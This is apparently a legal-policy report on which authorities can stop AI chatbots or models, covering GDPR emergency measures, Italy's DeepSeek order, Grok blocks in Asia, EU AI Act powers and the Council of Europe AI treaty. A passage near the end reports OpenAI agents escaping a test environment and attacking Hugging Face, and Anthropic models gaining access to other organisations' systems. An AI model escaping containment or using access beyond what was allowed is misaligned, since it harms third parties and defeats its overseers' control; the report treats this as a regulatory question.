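To stop ChatGPT today, the Garante would have to use Article 66 of the GDPR. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights and freedoms may skip the usual cooperation and order a provisional measure on its own territory. The measure takes effect immediately and lasts at most three months. The authority must send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Board and the European Commission, but does not need their approval. Colla listed Article 66 among the exceptions to the lead authority's power and found that it did not apply to the fine, which the Garante had imposed twenty months after the events.

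To keep a measure in place beyond three months, the authority needs support from the other authorities. It can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board takes by simple majority within two weeks. In May 2021 Hamburg's regulator barred Facebook for three months from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, but the Board saw no urgency and the ban lapsed. In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, stopped Meta from showing people in Norway advertising based on tracking their behaviour. The Board agreed with Norway that October and told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

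The three-month limit would rarely matter in an emergency. Italy's pause of ChatGPT and the American pause of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both have fitted easily within it. But under the GDPR, Italy can no longer keep a company with a European headquarters off its market indefinitely if the other regulators object.

A more serious restriction is that Article 66 allows action only to protect people whose personal data a company processes. That ground suits a chatbot that leaks conversations or generates false claims about named individuals much better than a model that helps its users build weapons, even though that model also processes its users' data. A regulator could present the weapons risk as a privacy matter, but a court that examined its reasons might recognise the pretext.

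### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). Two companies in Hangzhou and Beijing ran it, and neither had an establishment in the EU. There was therefore no lead authority, so Italy was free to act on its own, as it had been in March 2023, and it acted even faster this time.

On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

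The Garante explained its reasons in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The GDPR applied to the foreign companies because they were clearly offering the service in Italy, where anyone could use it. Their privacy policy was only in English and lacked an adequate legal basis for each use of data. They kept the data in China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires, had appointed no representative in the EU, and had failed to answer the Garante's main questions.

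The Garante acted urgently and before completing its investigation, but it called the limit on DeepSeek "definitive", whereas it had called the ChatGPT limit provisional. It set no conditions for DeepSeek's return. It relied on Article 58, as it had in 2023, rather than Article 66, so Article 66's three-month maximum did not apply. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026, almost fourteen months later.

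The effectiveness of Italy's ban on DeepSeek is hard to establish. Cross-Border Data Forum considers DeepSeek effectively excluded from the Italian market. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores by 30 January, but the companies had removed it themselves before the order. On the day of the order, the Garante found that the website was still accessible and that registered users could log in. Disobeying the order is a crime and can also lead to GDPR fines, but the Garante has few ways to collect a fine from a company with no office or representative in Europe. The prospect of readmission also gave the Garante little influence over DeepSeek, which denied ever having operated in Italy, whereas OpenAI wanted to return and negotiated within days.

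The order also did not restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, and the Garante's order applied only to the two Chinese companies. It did not stop an Italian company from running a copy on its own servers, which would send no data to Hangzhou or Beijing. That is a good outcome for a regulator worried about data in China, but the same order would achieve very little if a government considered the model dangerous.

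DeepSeek could also copy OpenAI's move to Ireland. *Establish, Then Escape?* counts a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, and warns that on the Roman court's reasoning, a new establishment in one member state would block every fine still pending in the others. The effect on Italy's ban is less clear. Under the Board's opinion, a later establishment changes nothing once an authority has taken a final decision, and the Garante called its limit definitive. But it issued the order while its investigation was still running, so DeepSeek's lawyers could argue that the case had never closed.

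### Ireland and the data for training Grok

The lead authority system takes power from Italy but gives Ireland more than any national regulator would have alone. X, the social network that Musk also owns, has its European headquarters in Dublin. In 2024 it began using its European users' public posts to train Grok. In August the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop this. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the case ended without a ruling. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

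This was a limited training pause. The Irish regulator had no control over xAI's engineers or computers, which were in the United States, but it did have power over the Dublin company that held the data, so it could cut off some of the training data. xAI could still train on everything else, and it released its next model, Grok-2, that same August. Public posts by Europeans are a small part of the text available to a developer, and losing them would hardly slow one that was building dangerous capabilities. The case is still a partial exception to the rule that only a state with power over the developer or its computers can order a training pause, because a state may also have power over a supplier.

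Two months earlier, in June 2024, the Irish regulator had obtained a similar result from Meta without going to court. Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU and the EEA. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the use of personal data in AI models, and the Board adopted one in December 2024. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way for users to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the data.

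Italy could not have achieved either result alone, because an Italian order would have covered only people in Italy. The drawback is that everyone depends on one country's regulator. If the Irish authority had seen no problem with X's plans, the other authorities could have acted under Article 66 on their own territory for three months and then asked the Board to overrule Ireland. That route worked for Norway, but it takes much longer than contacting the Irish authority directly.

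### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Around the turn of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them. They posted large numbers of sexualised images of women, and some of children. X first limited the image tool on its network to paying subscribers, who could still use it to make such images.

According to press reports from the time, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. The Malaysian communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two formal notices that month, and it considered their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. Both governments objected that the service was producing illegal sexual images, and neither had to consult a foreign regulator or find a data protection article that covered the case.

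On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, saying that X had introduced the required safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, when X had sent the government a letter listing its measures. The government made its permission conditional so that it could block Grok again if the abuse returned. As in Italy in 2023, the company regained access to its users by making changes and promising more.

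X was probably responding to pressure from several authorities when it changed its policy, so the two blocks should not get the credit. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Losing two mid-sized markets may have been among X's smaller concerns.

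The blocks were weak barriers. OpenAI had enforced Italy's pause itself, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia had to rely on local internet providers. Providers usually block a service by refusing to look up its address, and a user can get round this in a few minutes with a VPN or another lookup service. X stayed open in both countries, so people there could still see images that Grok had made for users elsewhere. Someone in Brazil could also still use Grok on a photograph taken from an Indonesian woman's profile. The blocks did make casual misuse at home harder, and both governments could offer to lift them in return for safeguards from X.

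### The European response to the same images

No EU member is known to have blocked Grok in those weeks. The main European law on such content, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Only the European Commission enforces these duties, so a national minister who thinks X has neglected them can complain to the Commission but cannot order X to comply.

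The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January, three days after Malaysia lifted its block. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, a larger penalty than Indonesia or Malaysia could threaten. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it finishes its investigation if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious harm to users. When it opened the case, it said it might do this if X made no meaningful changes.

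Taking a platform offline under the Act is a last resort. The Commission must first have tried its other powers without ending the violation. It can then ask the authority in the platform's home country, which for X is again Ireland, to go to court. The court can restrict access for four weeks at a time, but only if the violation causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety. Such a process could not produce a block over a weekend. (The EU AI Act divides powers over models in its own way.)

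Member states still had other options. Criminal law remains largely national, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of an investigation that included Grok's images. Under the EU's older e-Commerce Directive, a member state may also restrict a particular online service from another member state to protect minors or human dignity. It must normally ask the home country to act first, but in urgent cases it may act at once and notify the Commission, which then reviews the measure. It is unsettled how far a state could use this safeguard procedure against a platform the Commission already supervises.

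Article 66 of the GDPR offered another way, since an undressed image of a real person is personal data. The Garante had already opened an inquiry in 2025 after complaints about deepfakes, as Garante Privacy reports, and in October of that year it stopped Clothoff, an app for undressing people in photographs. Clothoff's operator was registered in the British Virgin Islands, so Italy needed nobody's consent. Grok's European operator on X is in Dublin, so the Garante would have had to prove urgency, and its measure could have lasted only three months. Urgency should not have been hard to prove while new images of children were appearing every day, and X changed its policy well within three months. The law therefore probably allowed Italy to do much of what Malaysia did. But a member state could expect the Commission and the Irish regulator to deal with the problem for the whole Union, so it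 had little reason to take on X alone. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry into the images on 17 February, after both Asian blocks had ended.

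## Who can stop a model under the EU AI Act

Italy's power to stop a chatbot under the EU AI Act depends on who made the model inside it, whereas under the GDPR it depends largely on whether the company behind the chatbot has a European headquarters. If the same company made the model and the chatbot, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, in most cases only the European Commission can enforce the Act against that company. A national authority can ask the Commission to act, but the Act gives it no power to stop the service while it waits.

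The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. In July 2026 the EU changed the division of powers over systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes line by line in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

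### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out these tasks. A national authority may ask the Commission to use these powers if it needs that help for its own tasks, but Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer.

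Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern at Union level. It does not need such a finding to request a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore request a withdrawal without first trying a milder measure, though the provider would probably argue in court that a milder one would have been enough.

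A provider normally has the right to be heard before an authority acts, with at least ten working days to respond. This right comes from *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an article of the EU's general regulation on product checks that the AI Act extends to model providers. An authority may skip the hearing if the matter is too urgent.

The European Commission also has an emergency procedure, set out in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Before opening proceedings for a fine, it may order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. It must have initial evidence of an infringement, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation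 entered into force on 10 August 2026.

A provider could challenge such an order in two ways. It could argue that it had met all its duties, since a model can be dangerous even when its provider has complied with the Act. This defence would often fail, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and an emergency caused by a model suggests that its provider did this badly. The provider could also argue that the Commission had no power to adopt a procedure for taking models off the market. The Commission relied on two provisions of the Act that let it arrange the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, and the provider could say that removing a model is not a detail of either.

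The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This group would include DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025.

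The Act offers little basis for a training pause. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission can keep a finished model off the EU market, but it cannot use these powers to stop a company in California from training the next one.

### Systems built on the provider's own model

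Before the amendment, Article 75 let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. It did not explicitly remove national authorities' powers over such systems. The new text makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" and extends the rule to companies in the same corporate group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot.

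Four kinds of system remain with national authorities even if one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, in so far as the Act places them under financial supervisors;
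- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also has exclusive competence over systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, and the four exceptions do not apply to these systems. Under this rule, Grok on X would fall under the AI Office even if X had bought the model from another company.

Exclusive competence covers providers, and deployers only if they are the provider or belong to its group. A bank that uses somebody else's chatbot therefore stays under national supervision. So does a Berlin company that builds a tutoring app on a model it buys from OpenAI, because it is the app's provider but did not make the model. German authorities can take the app off the German market, but the Act gives them no power over the model, which other apps can keep using.

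### The safeguard procedure for other systems

Articles 79 to 82 provide a safeguard procedure for systems left to member states. Each state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds an infringement, it orders the operator to correct the fault, withdraw the system or recall it.

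If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include a ban on its national market. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which may object. If nobody objects, the Act treats the measure as justified. Otherwise, the Commission decides whether it is. The deadlines are shorter for practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring.

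| Step | Ordinary infringement | Practice prohibited by Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must correct, withdraw or recall the system | Within the period the authority sets, at most 15 working days | Same |
| Other states or the Commission may object to the national measure | 3 months after notification | 30 days after notification |
| Commission must decide on a contested measure | 6 months after notification | 60 days after notification |

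The state can keep its ban in place while the others consider it, so a pause could last for months before the Commission decides. If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the state must withdraw the ban.

The procedure can also start quickly. Fifteen working days is a maximum, so an authority could give the operator one day, and it can skip the ten-day hearing in urgent cases. The evaluation is more likely to cause delay, because the authority has to find an infringement before it can order anything. If it needs information about another company's model, it may have to ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it.

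A provider might try to avoid the stricter rules by declaring that its system is not high-risk. Article 80 lets the authority review that classification and order the provider to comply. If the provider does not comply, the authority can take the same provisional measures as under Article 79.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. It also requires the authority to evaluate the system first, and the authority must consult the national body that protects fundamental rights before it orders the operator to remove the risk. The state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states, but the Commission has no deadline for its review. Unlike Article 79, Article 82 does not explicitly let the authority ban the system if the operator refuses, although in practice withdrawing the system could be the only way to remove the risk.

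This rule may apply to almost nothing at present. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, an authority probably cannot find that a system complies with them. Systems on the market by those dates will mostly be exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly.

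Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. A national authority can act against a small undressing app that runs on another company's model, but it would have to ask the AI Office to intervene if Grok produced such images on X again.

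### A chatbot that must be off within 48 hours

Suppose the Austrian government learns on a Friday evening that a popular American chatbot is guiding users through attacks on hospital networks. The same company developed the chatbot and its underlying model, and none of the exceptions applies. The government wants the service switched off by Sunday evening.

The Commission decides about the model, and its AI Office decides about the chatbot. Austria can make a request about each.

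For the chatbot, Article 75(2a) lets an Austrian market surveillance authority ask the AI Office to assess a suspected infringement. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions the company may have broken and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but has up to four months to announce whether it will use its powers. It has no fixed deadline for any measure it then takes.

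The request must also go through Austria's single point of contact, the national office that handles communication under the Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list named such offices for only eight of the 27 member states. States may have filled these gaps since, but it would help a government to check before an emergency.

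Under Article 88, Austria can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. The Austrian authority would have to show that this was necessary and proportionate for its work under the Act, which might be difficult if the Act gives it no role in supervising the chatbot.

If the Commission agrees with Austria, it could in principle meet the 48-hour deadline. It could order interim measures against the model, or the AI Office could order the company to withdraw the chatbot without a hearing because of the urgency. The AI Office would have to notify the national authorities first but would not need their consent. A company that defied the withdrawal order could face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. However, officials would have only one weekend to gather evidence, identify an apparent infringement and draft a decision that could survive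 in court.

If the Commission hesitates, Austria has no interim power over the provider under the Act. Only the authority responsible for the system can take provisional measures under Article 79, and that authority is now the AI Office. Article 82 probably doesn't help Austria either, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot normally isn't one. Austria could argue that the AI Office's exclusive competence covers only the enforcement of obligations and so excludes Article 82, which deals with systems that meet their obligations. But according to the amending regulation, the AI Office has the same role for these systems as a national authority has for others, which suggests that its competence includes Article 82.

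Austria keeps its powers over local businesses that use the chatbot, but those businesses have only narrow duties under the Act. Private individuals who use a chatbot for personal purposes do not count as deployers. The government could tell its own ministries and public hospitals to stop using the chatbot, as any customer can. It could also act under data protection, consumer protection and general product safety rules, which the Act leaves in place. The GDPR's emergency measure would be the quickest of these options, but Austria could use it only on data protection grounds.

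### National security and the EU treaties

Austria's best argument for going further rests on Article 2(3), under which the Act does not affect member states' competences concerning national security. The same paragraph excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but that exclusion wouldn't cover a public chatbot. Austria would instead argue that it was issuing a security order under its own law, not enforcing the AI Act, so the AI Office's exclusive competence did not apply.

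The argument works only if Austrian law gives some authority the power to issue such an order, because Article 2(3) preserves national powers and does not create new ones.

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union supports the argument by making national security the sole responsibility of each member state. But in its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law covered duties that states imposed on private companies, even if the purpose was national security. The case concerned French and Belgian laws that made communications companies retain customers' data. An order to a chatbot company resembles those duties, so a court might require Austria to show that its order was necessary and proportionate.

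The judgment also limits what counts as national security. The Court described it as protection against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population or the state. A model that helps attackers disable hospitals could fit that description, but a chatbot that invents scandals about private citizens would not, however much it harmed them.

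The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains three more provisions that a government might consider. One of them, Article 114(10), directs the EU legislature to include a safeguard clause allowing provisional national measures in harmonising laws "in appropriate cases", but does not itself authorise a state to act. Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act are such a clause. Austria could argue that the 2026 amendment should have kept a safeguard for chatbots under the AI Office, but the deadline for asking the Court to annul the amendment passed in October 2026. Raising the point later, in a dispute over a particular ban, would not get the chatbot switched off by Sunday.

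Article 346 lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only measures connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. A general chatbot is none of these, even if some people use it for attacks. The article also lets a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Austria could use this to protect an intelligence source, but its request to the AI Office would then contain less of the evidence that the Act requires.

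Article 347 covers measures that a state takes in more extreme situations, namely serious internal disturbances, war, or international tension that amounts to a threat of war. Member states must consult one another about the effects on the common market, but the state taking the measures does not need the others' consent. Greece relied on this provision for the trade embargo it imposed in February 1994 on what is now North Macedonia. The Commission took Greece to court, but in June the Court refused to suspend the embargo. Greece lifted it in 1995, and the case ended without a judgment. A government that could plausibly invoke Article 347 might therefore keep a ban in place for a long time, but a dangerous chatbot would first have to contribute to a crisis on that scale.

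The national security argument is the most realistic of these, mainly because Austria needs it to hold for only two days. The Commission would need months to bring infringement proceedings to court. The company could move faster by asking an Austrian court to suspend the order, but even an urgent application takes time. The order would probably stay in force through the weekend and become harder to defend each week that the Commission saw no need for its own measures.

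### The case for one authority

The strongest reason to leave the decision to the Commission is that one withdrawal order covers all 27 member states, whereas an Austrian ban would leave the chatbot available in Germany. A national ban would do little to protect Austria's hospitals unless other states followed, because the attackers in the example could target them from outside the country. A company is also more likely to change its product when it could lose the whole EU market.

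The Commission can also find out more, because its implementing regulation lets it demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and even the same access that the provider's employees have. Few national authorities could make good use of such access, and 27 separate inspections would take the company's engineers away from fixing the fault. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that the Act's reliance on national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement. Unlike under the GDPR, a company also cannot change its supervisor by moving its headquarters.

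These advantages depend on the Commission being able and willing to act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. A small team could still handle one emergency, since a weekend decision needs a few good engineers and lawyers more than hundreds of inspectors, but it would struggle if several models caused problems at once.

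Unwillingness to act is harder to fix. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the affected companies are based, so it has its own reasons to fear the American backlash that Wilkinson and colleagues describe. Under exclusive competence, a hesitant Commission can hold back all 27 member states, whereas under purely national enforcement one hesitant government cannot prevent its neighbours from acting. A state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would first have to make a formal demand and give the Commission two months to respond.

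The Commission might also misjudge a danger concentrated in one country. A model that produces convincing false emergency warnings in Estonian could cause panic in Estonia without posing an obvious risk to the Union as a whole. Estonian officials would probably notice the problem first and understand it best.

Under the current rules, a dangerous service can stay online while the AI Office considers a request. The EU could have reduced this risk and kept most of the benefits of central control by letting a national authority suspend a chatbot for a few weeks. The authority would have to notify the Commission immediately, and the Commission could end or extend the suspension. The GDPR already has a similar procedure. Companies would object that a single nervous government could interrupt their service. That risk is real, but a short time limit and a quick review would contain it.

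### What the Commission has done with its powers

As of early December 2026, no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model was publicly known. The Commission had used its new powers mainly to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that companies with the most capable models received additional questions about systemic risk.

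The Commission later sent more pointed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded details about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of use. At that point, it had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty.

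*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico, calls this an investigation, but the steps it describes are requests for information. They followed a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on 9 October, about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The requests are weak evidence of how the Commission would behave in an emergency, because its powers over models began only in August and the companies had already dealt with the immediate incidents. The requests show that the Commission is willing to question large American developers, but it remains unknown whether the Commission would take a product away from millions of European users over a weekend.

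The incidents have also raised a dispute about whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because it excludes work done before a product reaches the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission could act against a model that its developer had never released. If they reject it, neither the Commission nor a national authority could use the Act to stop a model that escaped during testing, even if it was doing damage in Europe.

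## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Council of Europe, 2024) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It leaves decisions about general-purpose chatbots almost entirely to national governments, whereas the EU has moved most of these decisions from its member states to Brussels. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the EU. One of the treaty's clauses deals explicitly with moratoria and bans, so a government looking for an international right to pause AI might start there.

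### Signatures and ratifications

The Council of Europe's 46 members drafted the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU member state has signed in its own name.

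Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's duties, and only two signatories have ratified it. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no other ratifications.

As of early December 2026, the treaty was not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from member states. The treaty enters into force three to four months after the fifth ratification, so even if three more states ratified before the end of December, it would not be in force until 1 April 2027. In the meantime, general treaty law requires signatories only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

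China took no part in drafting the treaty. It can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

### What the moratorium clause requires

Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI. This duty applies only where the party itself considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

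The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty confirms that each party decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and whether to respond with a moratorium, a ban or something milder. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, but the clause would be hard to read any other way.

A party that does find a use incompatible cannot ignore that finding, because other provisions require it to keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations and to adopt measures that seek to address harm adequately. For example, if a government concludes that its police are using a face-recognition system in a way that violates people's rights, it could suspend the system, or keep it running and require an officer to check every match, if that would solve the problem.

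The clause also concerns "certain uses" of AI, so it is poorly suited to shutting down a dangerous model quickly. A moratorium on face recognition in schools is easy to define because the use and the place are specific. But if a chatbot helps criminals attack hospitals, that use is one among thousands, and criminals would ignore a moratorium on it. The government would have to stop the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses. Article 16 does not forbid this, but the government would be going beyond what it is meant to consider under the article.

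The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the drafters' views on how a party should use a moratorium. A party should consider one only if a use of AI poses an unacceptable risk, and it may first examine whether other measures could reduce that risk. It should provide for review so that it can lift the moratorium once the risk has fallen far enough or a remedy is available. The drafters also stress public consultation, which a government could hardly organise over a weekend but could hold after imposing the moratorium.

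The advice on review is sensible, and following it would have answered many of the questions members of Congress asked about the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the treaty itself sets no time limit for a moratorium and no test for ending one.

A summary on the Council of Europe's website describes the clause as a "possibility" for authorities to introduce bans or moratoria, which could mislead ministers. Article 16 imposes a duty to assess and names no authority that may issue an order, so a ministry that lacks the power to stop a chatbot under national law would probably not gain it by ratifying the treaty.

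### Whether a party may be stricter

Article 22 makes the treaty a minimum standard. No provision may be interpreted as limiting a party's ability to grant wider protection than the treaty requires. If Canada ratified the treaty and then suspended a chatbot that met all its requirements, another party could not object under the treaty that Canada had gone too far.

A pause qualifies under the treaty only if it protects people. A government that blocked a chatbot for repeating criticism of the president would be restricting rights, and Article 21 preserves people's existing rights under national law and other treaties. In Europe, users or the company could challenge the block as a violation of freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. They could challenge a genuine safety measure on the same ground, but the government would have a much stronger defence.

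Article 22 removes only obstacles that the treaty itself might create, and there are hardly any of those. It does not override a trade agreement that guarantees foreign companies access to the market. Article 27(1) lets parties continue to apply earlier agreements on the same matters, as long as they do so consistently with the treaty's object and purpose. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists trade agreements among these and adds that parties cannot have obligations that would defeat that purpose. A government defending a pause could cite that last statement against a trading partner that had also ratified the treaty, but it would be of little use against one that had not.

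### Private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, such as running a commercial chatbot, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's main obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party announces its choice in a declaration, which it may change at any time.

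CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes this choice to differences between legal systems. The three declarations in the Dutch database show the range:

- Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies.
- The EU will do the same by means of the AI Act.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.

Ukraine's choice means the moratorium clause itself will not apply to commercial chatbots there. The clause applies if a Ukrainian ministry uses a chatbot to decide on benefits, but Ukraine may rely on other measures if a bank uses the same chatbot to decide on loans. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures need not be legislation and can be voluntary.

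This is a serious weakness for anyone who hoped the treaty would compel governments to control AI companies, but it does not reduce the power of a government that wants to do so. Ukraine chose fewer international duties towards the public but kept all the power over companies that its own law provides, so it could suspend a private chatbot as quickly as Norway could.

### Security, defence and research

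The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a model that also has security uses.

A state that pauses AI does not need the treaty's national security exemption, because pausing breaches no obligation in the treaty. The exemption therefore differs from a security exception in a trade agreement, which can excuse a state from an obligation it would otherwise breach. It mostly benefits governments that want to keep using AI. If the treaty had bound the United States, it would not have required the government even to assess whether the National Security Agency should stop using Mythos 5 for national security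 work.

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so the treaty has very little bearing on a training pause. The exclusion does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The test from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face plausibly could have done so. This wording helps regulators more than the AI Act's testing exemption does, because nobody has to show that the system reached a market. But it would bring only dangerous testing under the treaty, and each party would still decide how to respond.

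### Disputes and withdrawal

Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. They may take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, which can help them reach a settlement but cannot impose one. No court or arbitrator can hear the dispute unless both sides agree, and the treaty provides for no penalties.

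A government therefore risks nothing under this procedure, whether it pauses a foreign chatbot or ignores a dangerous one. The main outside check is a report that each party must submit to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. At home, each party must have an independent body with the powers to oversee its compliance, but the treaty does not specify that those powers include stopping a system.

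A party can leave the treaty at any time without giving a reason. Its departure takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so a party whose notice arrived on 10 January would be out on 1 May. A state seems unlikely to need to leave this treaty in order to pause AI, but if it did, the notice period would be too long for an emergency.

### The clause for EU members

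Article 27(2) requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with one another, while the treaty applies in full between them and all other parties. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause.

Suppose Austria joined the treaty in its own name and then banned an American chatbot whose provider had also made the underlying model. If the British government complained, and Britain had ratified, the treaty would apply and Austria could defend the ban by citing its right under the treaty to grant wider protection. If the European Commission complained, the AI Act would apply instead. Austria cannot impose such a ban itself under the Act, and it could not use the treaty as a defence.

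Austria might reply that EU rules apply only "without prejudice" to the treaty's object and purpose, and that leaving a dangerous chatbot online defeats that purpose. The Commission would answer that its AI Office can remove the danger. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision, and it would be unlikely to let a general phrase in the treaty override the AI Act's division of powers.

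The clause currently applies to no EU member state, since none has joined the treaty separately. The result is much the same without it, because EU law binds member states to agreements the EU concludes, and the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes that Act as full harmonisation, which limits how strict member states' own rules can be, and the treaty's Article 22 cannot raise that limit.

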